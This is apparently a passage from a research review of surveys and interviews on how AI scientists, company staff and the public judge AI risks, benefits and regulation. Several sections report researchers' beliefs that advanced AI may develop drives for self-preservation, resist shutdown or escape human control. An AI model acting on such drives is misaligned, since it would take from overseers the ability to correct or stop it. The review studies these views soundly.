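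The questions came from an earlier survey of 2,700 US adults, whom *Whose AI?* (Bao, Krause and colleagues, 2022) also sorted into five groups. None of these groups expected both high benefits and low risks, and the largest, a third of the public, thought the risks outweighed the benefits. The scientists were more hopeful overall, but they rated the risks about as likely as the public had. The surveys took place in 2020 and 2022, so some of the difference could reflect changes in AI or in the news about it.

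In 2025, Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard published a new comparison of scientists and the public in the *Journal of Risk Research*. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise its results, which differ noticeably from the dissertation's:

| Group | Scientists, dissertation | Scientists, 2025 article | US public, 2025 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 41% | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Supportive or positive | 23% | 20.6% | 4.4% |
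| Sceptical | 21% | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Ambiguous | 9% | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Indifferent | 6% | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Both publications appear to use the same survey, so the scientists did not change their minds between them. O'Donovan and colleagues report a sample of 2,352, the number of respondents before Bao's exclusions. The extra 153 people are far too few to explain why the share of sceptics fell by more than half.

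The most likely explanation is the change of method. The article used latent profile analysis, which also identifies groups but normally uses numerical scores rather than categories. The dissertation had treated "likely", "very likely" and "certain" as the same answer, so a scientist who called every risk "likely" and every benefit "somewhat likely" could look like a clear sceptic. On the full seven-point scale, those answers are only one point apart, and that scientist might fit better in the ambiguous group.

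The dissertation also compared groups from two separate analyses, which made it hard to label them consistently. Bao suggested analysing scientists and the public together in future. The article may have done this, since it has the same five groups for both populations and reports a small positive group among the public that did not appear in the earlier analysis.

About four in ten scientists were ambivalent by either method. The share who were sceptical is much less certain because it depends on how the analyst separates mild doubt from firm doubt.

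### How much the values predicted

Bao also used regression, a method that estimates how an outcome changes with one characteristic when the others in the analysis stay the same. The table gives standardised coefficients, written β, which allow comparison between characteristics measured on different scales. Zero means no relationship, and a minus sign means people who scored higher on the characteristic saw less risk or less benefit.

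| Characteristic | Perceived risk (β) | Perceived benefit (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Social conservatism | −.11 | .10 |
| Economic conservatism | −.07 | .10 |
| Deference to scientific authority | −.09 | .09 |
| Belief in science as a way of knowing | −.03 (could be chance) | .22 |
| Attention to political news | .16 | −.03 (could be chance) |
| Attention to science news | .07 | .06 |

Conservative scientists tended to see lower risks and higher benefits from AI than liberal scientists did. Scientists who thought that scientists know best also tended to see lower risks and higher benefits. Belief in science was the strongest predictor of perceived benefit, but it did not reliably predict perceived risk.

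To see how large these relationships are, take two scientists who differ only on social issues, where one is very liberal and the other very conservative. They are four steps apart on the five-point scale. In the original units, each step towards conservatism went with a fall of 0.12 points in perceived risk, so the model predicts a difference of

4 × 0.12 = 0.48 points

on the seven-point risk scale. The average rating was 4.8, so this is a difference of about half a point between people at opposite ends of the political scale. If they were also at opposite ends on economic issues, the predicted difference would grow to 0.76 points.

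Individual scientists vary much more than this. If their answers are scattered around the model's predictions in a bell curve, then in pairs of scientists who differ only on social issues, the very liberal one would see more risk than the very conservative one about 63 per cent of the time.

Even the half-point figure overstates the typical differences in the field, because few of the scientists were very conservative. Many more were between very liberal and moderate, and moving across that range lowers predicted risk by only 0.24 points.

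Adding values (ideology, deference and belief in science) to the model raised the share of variation it explained in scientists' answers by 4.6 percentage points for perceived risk and 8.6 points for perceived benefit. The full model, which also included age, gender, news habits and field of research, explained about 10 per cent of the variation in perceived risk and 12 per cent in perceived benefit.

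These figures could be too low or too high. Brief questions measure values imprecisely, which usually makes relationships look weaker than they are. But Bao added values to the model before news habits, so any predictive power the two shared was counted as belonging to values. Values could account for most of the disagreement about risk only if they were several times more important than they appear.

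How much risk scientists saw was also almost unrelated to how much benefit they saw. The correlation was −0.08, even weaker than the one Philipp Brauner's team found among experts when asking about different effects.

### Politics, news and cause

Political ideology predicted whether scientists were sceptical or ambivalent more clearly than whether they were supportive or ambivalent. Both sceptical and ambivalent scientists saw high risks, but the sceptics saw fewer benefits. The odds of being sceptical rather than ambivalent fell by 28% with each step towards conservatism on social issues, so they were roughly half as high for moderates as for the very liberal. Once Bao adjusted for other characteristics, ideology did not reliably predict whether scientists who saw high benefits saw low risks (the supportive group) or high risks (the ambivalent group).

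The choice of questions may partly explain the political pattern. Two of the four benefits concerned national security and terrorism, which conservatives often emphasise, while inequality is a typical concern of the left. Sceptical scientists were particularly doubtful about the two security benefits and gave middling ratings to AI's effects on health and the economy. They were also much more worried than supportive scientists that AI would worsen racial discrimination, averaging 3.89 on a five-point scale compared with 2.37. A survey that asked about engineered pandemics or an AI system escaping control might have found a smaller or reversed political difference.

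The questionnaire asked by what year AI would be able to learn anything a human can do. None of the dissertation's four studies uses the answers, which could show whether political ideology also predicts researchers' forecasts.

Attention to political news was the best single predictor of perceived risk. Bao suggests that scientists may learn from the news how AI affects people whose lives are unlike their own. But scientists may follow politics more closely because they are already worried about inequality or civil liberties.

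Values and concern about AI could also be linked in several ways. Liberal politics might lead scientists to notice social harm, or the same upbringing or workplace might encourage both liberal politics and concern about technology. Some scientists may have changed their opinion of scientific authority after seeing what companies did with AI. Researchers would have to survey the same people repeatedly to find out whether the values or the concern came first.

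### Speed and regulation

Bao's respondents also rated several statements about policy from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages differed clearly between groups:

| Group | Advancing AI quickly matters more than protecting society from its unknown risks | Existing regulations for AI applications are sufficient | Regulating AI may significantly slow important scientific progress |
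|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 2.70 | 2.60 | 3.35 |
| Indifferent-leaning | 2.38 | 2.47 | 3.05 |
| Ambiguous-leaning | 2.35 | 2.38 | 3.21 |
| Ambivalent | 2.29 | 2.19 | 3.32 |
| Sceptical | 1.83 | 1.87 | 2.95 |

The supportive group is the closest in the survey to the enthusiasts whom critics of techno-optimism have in mind, yet even it leaned against the accelerationist view that speed should come before protection. Its average was 2.70, below the neutral point of 3. Some members surely favored speed, since the average is compatible with strong disagreement within the group.

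Scientists' opinions about speed were related to both the benefits and the risks they saw in AI. Supportive and ambivalent scientists saw similarly high benefits, but the ambivalent ones saw more risk and scored 0.41 points lower on the statement about speed. Sceptical scientists scored another 0.46 points lower than the ambivalent group, which saw similarly high risks but more benefit. Expecting large benefits from AI was therefore associated with somewhat more tolerance for speed, even among scientists who saw serious risks. The groups also differed in other ways, including their politics, so beliefs about AI may not fully explain either difference.

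As with the similar question in the UCL survey, disagreeing with the statement about speed does not imply support for a slowdown. Bao did not ask about pausing research, limiting computing power or requiring a licence for powerful models.

The answers about regulation come closer to showing what scientists might give up for safety. Ambivalent scientists leaned towards thinking that regulation may significantly slow scientific progress, but they also thought existing rules for AI applications were insufficient. Many may therefore have been willing to accept somewhat slower progress in exchange for better rules, although Bao did not ask them about this trade-off directly.

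In a separate analysis, Bao asked which of 13 kinds of people and organisations should have a say in new AI regulations. Ninety-one per cent of scientists chose university scientists and 76 per cent chose citizens, but only 47 per cent chose large technology companies and 43 per cent the White House. Thirty per cent of respondents fell into a group that wanted almost everyone on the list to have a say, and another 17 per cent into one that was reluctant to include most of them. Members of the second group supported university scientists more often than anyone else on the list, but still less often than other respondents did.

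Scientists were more likely to be in the reluctant group than in the inclusive one if they thought that scientists know best, saw fewer risks in AI, or considered existing regulation sufficient. Bao did not include political ideology in this analysis, so it does not show whether liberal and conservative scientists wanted different people to write the rules. It also does not show how strict they wanted the rules to be, since someone could support including everyone in the hope of blocking regulation.

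### Nanotechnology and synthetic biology

Bao's review of earlier research cites a study of synthetic biologists, who redesign living things or build new biological parts. Emily Howell's team found that socially conservative synthetic biologists saw fewer benefits in their field than liberal ones did, though politics made no difference to the risks they saw. This is evidence against the idea that political conservatism makes scientists optimistic about technology in general.

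This is the reverse of Bao's result for benefits, possibly because the technologies raise different political issues. Some conservatives have religious objections to redesigning life, while Bao's list of benefits included national security. The contrast suggests that scientists' politics affect how they judge particular uses of a technology more than how optimistic they are about technology in general.

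Research on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at extremely small scales, also found that politics played a limited role. According to Bao's review, liberal and conservative nanotechnology scientists did not differ in their support for regulating academic and commercial work, but those who thought the risks were large relative to the benefits were more likely to support regulation.

Shirley Ho's team found that scientists' views of nanotechnology depended more on deference to scientific authority and trust in scientists, while the public's views depended more on politics and religion. The AI scientists Bao surveyed only partly fit this pattern, because their politics predicted their views of AI about as well as their deference did. Deference has predicted views more consistently than politics across technologies. In Bao's survey and in earlier studies of both scientists and the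 public, people who deferred more to scientific authority usually expected greater benefits from the technology.

A scientist's field can matter too. In another nanotechnology study, scientists from different disciplines largely agreed about the benefits but disagreed about the risks. Physicists and chemists thought the benefits clearly outweighed the risks, while toxicologists, life scientists and social scientists saw the two as comparable. Toxicologists are trained to study how substances harm living things, which may have helped them see dangers that physicists overlooked. It may also have made them too quick to expect harm.

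Bao found smaller differences between disciplines in AI. Life scientists saw slightly lower risks and lower benefits than computer scientists, and social scientists did not differ reliably from computer scientists on either. The 16 per cent of respondents who worked on AI's ethics and effects on society saw somewhat more risk and less benefit than their colleagues, a result closer to the one for toxicologists. Bao did not identify AI safety specialists as a separate group.

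The relationship between age and optimism also varied by field. Older scientists saw fewer benefits than younger ones in nanotechnology and synthetic biology, but older AI scientists saw about the same benefits as younger ones and lower risks. The surveys took place years apart and covered different harms, so exact comparisons aren't possible. Still, they give little reason to think that one set of values determines how scientists judge every new technology.

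### After ChatGPT

Bao's survey ended about seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the 2025 article, though published later, uses no newer data. Scientists have since had far more experience of capable AI systems, and may have had to think harder about dangers that Bao's questions left out. Their values could now predict their views of AI risk more strongly, if AI has become a more political subject, or less strongly, if experience of the same systems has brought their views closer together.

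Nobody appears to have repeated Bao's full analysis with AI scientists. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* surveyed researchers in 2024 about both their politics and the dangers of AI that can feel, so its data could partly update that analysis. The data would not cover the more familiar risks from AI systems that feel nothing.

University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline 1* (2026) provides more recent evidence about the public, from a survey of 2,519 US adults in October 2025. Opinions about AI were not politically polarised, although supporters of different parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. This makes it less likely that AI scientists are simply repeating a national partisan argument, but they follow the subject more closely than the public and could be more divided.

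*Conditional Values* (2026) analysed 24 samples from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. It grouped respondents by their values, without using their opinions of AI, and then compared how favourably the groups viewed AI. Group membership accounted for only 0.7 per cent of the variation in whether people viewed AI favourably, and every group contained many people who did and many who did not.

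That is much less than the 4.6 and 8.6 percentage points that values added in Bao's study, but differences between the two analyses would widen the gap. Sorting people into a few broad groups discards information about their individual values, and a favourable or unfavourable answer is less precise than an average of four ratings. Bao's measures were also more closely related to the subject, since two of the three were about science itself.

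## Interviews and reading experiments on why researchers disagree about risk

Values explained only a small part of the disagreement about risk among the AI scientists Bao surveyed. Researchers may disagree mainly because they have different ideas of what AI is, particularly about whether an advanced system would have its own aims. Some may also be unconcerned because they have never encountered the arguments for concern. Surveys and interviews support the first explanation fairly well, but unfamiliarity seems to account for only part of the difference.

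### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field's 2025 survey of 111 experts shows which beliefs are associated with concern about AI. He emailed 1,090 people who had published a paper or worked in machine learning for at least a year, most of them NeurIPS conference authors, and about 10 per cent responded. Only 9 per cent of respondents were safety researchers, most of whom Field reached through a fellowship programme in Cambridge. The survey defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

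Field turned common objections to AI safety into short statements, which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed and the average rating in each profession:

| Statement, in brief | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
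| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AI will be a tool without its own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
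| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Respondents who thought future AI would be a tool without goals were more likely to think that people could always turn it off and that catastrophic risks were overstated. Field calls this the view of AI as a "controllable tool". Respondents who expected AI to develop a drive for self-preservation were more likely to think technical researchers should be concerned. He calls this the view of AI as an "uncontrollable agent".

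People with these two outlooks also differed over speed. Field asked when humanity should build AGI, offering four answers: never; eventually, but not soon; soon, but not as fast as possible; and as fast as possible. Those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on a five-point scale when asked whether people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. That gap is large, and much larger than the half-point between very liberal and very conservative scientists in Bao's model. The comparison is rough, because the scales differ and beliefs about AI are bound to be more closely related to each other than to politics.

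Field did not ask about politics, human enhancement or optimism about technology, so his survey cannot show whether his respondents' beliefs about control matter more than their ideology. Ideology might also influence those beliefs, since a researcher who is eager for AGI to cure diseases has a motive to believe that the off switch will work. The labels describe beliefs that tend to go together, but Field did not use a method such as latent class analysis to sort his respondents into groups, and many of them may hold a mixture of both views.

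The differences between professions rest on very few people, apparently seven safety researchers and 14 people in industry. Even so, safety researchers agreed so much less than everyone else that risks are overstated that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Academics and industry respondents differed by only 0.3 points on the same statement, which could easily be chance. Most safety researchers wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon", while about 36 per cent of industry respondents, or five people, seem to have wanted rapid development.

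Support for safety work was much broader than fear of catastrophe. 77 per cent of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent thought people overstate those risks, so at least 20 per cent must have held both views. Industry respondents were the most likely to call the risks overstated, but the least likely to say that safety work slows progress and wastes time. The statement about safety work combines two complaints, however, so someone who thinks it slows progress but is worth the delay would probably have disagreed.

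### The reasons researchers give

Field took his statements from interviews that Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford University, conducted in February and March 2022. Gates spoke to 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, and 92 of them came from the author lists of papers submitted to two leading conferences. Most of these researchers had thought little about the subject before ChatGPT was released, so the interviews are now mainly of historical interest as a record of first reactions.

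Gates presented two arguments for concern. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off or limiting them. Fifty-five of the 97 researchers accepted the first argument at some point in the conversation, and the same number accepted the second.

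Those who rejected the arguments mostly gave practical reasons. Some expected that developers would solve alignment in the normal course of their work, or that tests would catch faults before release. Others thought designers would choose safer goals for the system or that people would supervise it. Seventeen researchers considered misuse a bigger problem. The most common objections did not include the claims that AI's benefits would justify a risk of extinction or that replacing humanity would be acceptable. But Gates had asked whether the arguments were valid, which invited answers about facts.

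Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for disagreements about values as well as facts. They used several language models to split what guests had said on Lex Fridman's technology podcast into separate premises and label each one as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value. They compared optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones to find the premises on which speakers contradicted each other. On existential risk, the disagreements came mainly from forecasts and claims about cause and effect.

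Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy illustrate the result. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can currently do, but they differ over how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun argues that people's own AI assistants will block manipulative AI, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and that breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy argues that permanent control of AI would require extremely complex software to remain free of errors for a century or more, which nobody has achieved, and that an existential disaster leaves no second chance.

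The method can detect conflicts over values, because it found more of them in the podcast's discussions of AI and human relationships, where guests disagreed about what counts as real companionship. But it may miss some, because speakers left 42.5 per cent of their value premises unstated, compared with about 9 per cent of their factual ones, and the language models often had to infer what a guest valued. A guest who would accept a small chance of extinction in exchange for an end to ageing might not want to say so to a large audience. Podcast guests are also mostly prominent people, whose reasons may differ from those of ordinary researchers.

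### Who knows the arguments

Field also tested whether respondents who were less concerned about AI risk were less familiar with AI safety, by asking how well they knew four ideas from the field. *Scalable oversight* means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. *Instrumental convergence* is the tendency of agents with very different aims to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation. *Coherent extrapolated volition* is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

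| Idea | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew a little | Knew a fair amount, or knew it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

The abstract of Field's paper misleadingly states that only 21 per cent of experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. That figure is the share who knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. At least 37 per cent knew a little or more, and some of the other 63 per cent had heard the term without knowing what it meant.

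Researchers can also know an idea without knowing its name. Fifty-one per cent expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most had little or no knowledge of instrumental convergence, the usual argument for expecting such drives. Even competent researchers can be unfamiliar with technical terms. Forty-three per cent of the experts had little or no familiarity with "empirical risk minimisation", a standard term in machine learning theory.

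People who knew the safety terms were somewhat more concerned. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity could account for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight, 15 per cent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

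The safety researchers probably account for part of that gap, because they know these terms from their work. Their average was 1.29, so none of the seven can have agreed that people can always turn AI off. If all seven knew about scalable oversight, leaving them out would raise the 15 per cent to just over 20 per cent. A sizeable gap would remain among the other researchers, but it would be based on about 20 people who knew the term.

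### What happens when people read or hear the arguments

If ignorance causes low concern, learning the arguments should make people more concerned. Field tested this by having survey software assign each respondent at random to read one of four short texts:

- an excerpt from Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, summarising the case for worrying about alignment
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which warns about several technologies
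- part of *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, with a vivid scenario set in the near future
- a *Wired* news article about preventing the malicious use of AI, which did not mention AGI or extinction and served as the comparison

Respondents rated nine statements before and after reading, the eight in the table of professions and one about the moral standing of AI. Their views shifted slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Reactions to Aschenbrenner's scenario were similar to reactions to the news article. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most plausible of the four texts.

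Field sees the result as a sign that experts have stable worldviews that a few minutes' reading does not easily change, but the experiment was too small to establish this. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If individual ratings typically moved by 0.8 points up or down, an experiment of that size would reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 points between two texts, and could have missed a smaller effect. The result gives reason to doubt that a short article can transform an expert's opinion, but it cannot show what a book or a month of discussion would do.

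Respondents' comments suggest that some of them distrusted the style of argument. One complained that a text extrapolated from past progress the way Ray Kurzweil's books do. Gates and Collin Burns met similar objections in an earlier pilot study, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* (2022), in which 28 machine-learning researchers rated several readings and a talk. The researchers preferred technical pieces, usually by people in their own field, and criticised others as philosophical, speculative or too focused on existential risk. Their favourite was a series of blog posts by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt. As readers of the study pointed out, Steinhardt's posts say little about existential risk, so the researchers may have liked the series because they had to accept less to agree with it. Gates and Burns measured whether people liked and agreed with the texts, but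 didn't test whether anyone changed their mind.

A longer event at Harvard University in March 2026 had a clearer effect, though on a different audience. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk on why superintelligence could cause extinction, followed by about 35 minutes of conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments, and then questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The 89 people who completed surveys both before and after estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. People who knew less about the arguments moved more:

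| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effects of an evening with a persuasive speaker and of answering the same questions twice. Soares was the speaker and a co-author. People chose to attend an event about his and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers in any subject. "Expert" was a self-rating of knowledge about the arguments, and a change among two such people means little. The study also does not show whether anyone's estimate was still higher a week later.

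### Whether ignorance or low concern comes first

At the Harvard event, people new to the arguments were easier to persuade, but beforehand they had been no less worried than people who knew the arguments well. If ignorance generally caused low concern, the newcomers should have started with lower estimates of the risk. However, this audience was already unusually worried, and people who had never heard the arguments and saw no danger probably did not attend.

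Gates's interviews are more informative here because they reached researchers who had not sought out the subject. Only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment. Of the roughly 57 who hadn't, 30 (about 53 per cent) accepted the argument about designers' intentions as soon as Gates explained it, compared with about 64 per cent of those who already knew the term. Prior familiarity therefore made a modest difference. Some researchers may have agreed out of politeness to the interviewer.

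Five or six months later, 42 of the 82 researchers who answered a follow-up email told Gates that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Twelve had done something new at work because of it. The question about beliefs did not distinguish between becoming more worried and becoming less worried. Researchers who had rejected the argument about designers' intentions were slightly more likely to report an effect than those who had accepted it. Gates reports in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* (2023) that none of the 12 had said during the interview that they were interested in working on alignment.

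Low concern can also cause ignorance. A researcher who thinks AGI is centuries away has little reason to study how to control it. Gates found that expecting AGI to arrive at some point was nearly a prerequisite for accepting both arguments, although many who expected it rejected at least one of them. The UCL survey likewise found more concern about existential risk among researchers who thought AGI inevitable. Expecting AGI could therefore lead researchers both to read about safety and to worry about it, even if the reading changed nobody's mind. In that case, evidence of rapid progress in AI might persuade more researchers than a summary of the safety literature would.

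The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the most demanding test of whether ignorance explains the disagreement. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 specialists who were worried about AI, recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy and other effective altruists, and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The participants read, forecast and debated for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

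The two groups barely converged. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Unfamiliarity cannot explain a gap that survived this much study. Different forecasts of when AI will match people at most economically important mental tasks cannot explain it either, since both groups thought there was about a 90 per cent chance of this by 2100. The groups disagreed about what would follow. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

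The institute traced part of the disagreement to broader assumptions. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worried participants started from what happened to less intelligent species after humans arrived. These are worldviews in a sense, but they concern how the world works and what counts as good evidence, and a transhumanist could hold either. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds over time, which suggests that social surroundings matter as well as arguments. The results may not apply to AI researchers in general, because most of the sceptics were forecasters and the institute had chosen people who disagreed strongly.

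### Companies, universities and limits on AI

Social surroundings also came up in the 25 interviews that Field and colleagues held in 2025. All the interviewees from leading AI companies said that they and their colleagues regularly discussed AI systems that improve themselves, and some added that their leaders encouraged it. One academic said that anyone who raised such ideas at a university risked being seen as "a bit of a crackpot". If that is typical, some academics may know little about the arguments about the danger because their colleagues discourage the subject.

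Company researchers mostly saw a clear path from today's coding assistants to AI that does AI research by itself. Academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Interviewees offered several explanations for the split. Company staff have seen earlier objections proved wrong as their systems improved, and people who already believe in AGI are more likely to join these companies. Investors also reward bold claims, whereas universities reward criticism, and academics remember decades of broken promises about AI.

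This split is compatible with Field's survey, in which people in industry were, if anything, slightly less worried than academics. Field counted engineers and researchers at any company as industry, whereas seven of the 25 interviewees worked at the companies building the most powerful models and four more used to. Gates had also found no clear difference between industry and academia.

Eighteen of the 25 interviewees said that automated AI research would amplify other dangers, and 17 feared that AI would progress too quickly for people to understand or regulate it. These fears help explain why 20 interviewees ranked automated AI research among the most urgent risks. The recruitment method probably raised these numbers. Field and colleagues found some of the 182 researchers they invited by searching for papers on self-improving AI, and people who considered the subject unimportant had little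 reason to accept.

Field and colleagues found that even interviewees who agreed on the risk were divided over "red lines", meaning thresholds that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. One objection was that a threshold precise enough to measure, such as a test score, would no longer capture the danger people care about. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance, or worried that enforcement would require intolerable surveillance. A company researcher feared that a limit set too early would block useful progress and later look silly. A former company researcher saw merit in such crude rules, calling them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

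Almost all the interviewees favoured transparency measures, such as requiring companies to report how far they have automated their own research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep AI that could do such research for internal use, and a fifth expected them to release it. Without reporting rules, outsiders might not know how close a company was to a red line, or that it had already crossed one.

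## Surveys of AI company staff, safety specialists and researchers in China

Most respondents to large surveys of AI researchers work at universities, and many study problems far removed from AGI. Smaller surveys have reached employees of one leading company, specialists in AI safety, and researchers in China. In each case, how people came to be in the sample explains much of the result.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

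In August 2026 Anthropic polled its own employees about the future of AI, and the polling company Morning Consult put mostly the same questions to American adults. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared the answers of 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults. One set of questions described eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and asked when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled expert. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but very different expectations for 2030:

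| Answer | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Average share of their own work that AI will be able to do by 2030 | 75% | 28% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | Over half | 5% |
| With AI, a suitable task already takes a quarter of the time or less | 59% | 26% |
| Economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 17.1% | 5.4% |

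The figures on work cover only adults who have jobs, and the figure on time saved covers only those who use AI at work. For the last row, Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model. Growth of 17.1 per cent a year would double the economy in less than four and a half years, compared with about 13 years at 5.4 per cent. According to Park's (2026) Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed more to this gap than any other answer.

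Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. Sacher and colleagues therefore think that staff and the public have similar theories of the labour market but different experiences of AI. Philipp Brauner's team had similarly found that experts in Germany were more positive about AI than the public mainly because they expected different things from it.

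Anthropic's employees have unusual experience with AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. But daily use probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because staff did not also have a higher opinion of what AI can do today. Perhaps working there teaches them how quickly it improves.

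Hiring could produce the same gap without anyone learning anything, because people who expect little from AI have less reason to apply to Anthropic. The company also screens applicants for their attitude to safety. *CEO还是“教主”？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, cites a TIME report on Anthropic's "culture interview". One sample question is whether applicants would accept their shares becoming worthless if the company held back a product because it could not guarantee its safety. An interview like this favours people who take the dangers seriously or can at least talk as if they do.

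Employees who hold shares also have a financial reason to believe in powerful AI. By mid-August, the press was reporting that Anthropic was meeting investors ahead of an initial public offering. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity and now worth $1 trillion. Recent recruits may have joined for different reasons from the founders, so comparing staff by the year they joined could help separate conviction from self-interest.

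The poll has other limits. Its 1,334 respondents came from every department, including sales, so it is not a survey of AI researchers. Anthropic did not weight their answers or otherwise correct for the possibility that enthusiasts were more likely to reply. Morning Consult offered the public a "don't know" option, which 12 to 21 per cent chose, depending on the question, and the analysis left those answers out. Counting them would lower the public's 39 per cent to between 31 and 34 per cent. When Morning Consult repeated the poll with 7,613 adults in September, the figure was 44 per cent. None of this comes close to explaining the gap of 52 percentage points.

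The poll's choice of topics is a more serious limit on what it can show about techno-optimism. The questions covered what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save and whether displaced workers will find new jobs. The 91 per cent figure therefore measures how powerful staff think AI will become, but does not measure whether they would like it to arrive sooner.

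These numbers also can't be assumed to hold at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 because they believed that more capable AI brought a greater risk of catastrophe, and that history may attract unusual people. It is unclear whether staff elsewhere expect as much from AI, how many of them fear it, and how those who fear it differ from their colleagues. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 about pacing AI development, but the signatures don't show what other employees think. Asking people in similar jobs at several companies the same questions would show how much of the result is peculiar to Anthropic.

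### Leaders in existential risk

People who work on existential risk expect AGI almost as soon as Anthropic's staff expect Nobel-level discoveries, and their answers clearly show that they are worried. The Summit on Existential Security is a small, invitation-only conference for leaders in the field. In February 2026 its organisers surveyed people who were about to attend, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly.

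The median respondent gave a 25 per cent chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The average was 34 per cent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. In Grace's 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of a similar outcome. The comparison is imperfect because Grace asked only about AI, while the summit's organisers asked about any cause. One attendee was thinking mostly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

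The median date for an even chance of AGI was 2033. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. That includes a lot of physical work, and several respondents said they would have given earlier dates for office jobs alone. Two or three months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050, using a definition that leaves out mainly physical occupations.

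Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in timelines could account for about 6 per cent of the variation in their risk estimates. Even within this small community, people with similar timelines can disagree widely about the risk.

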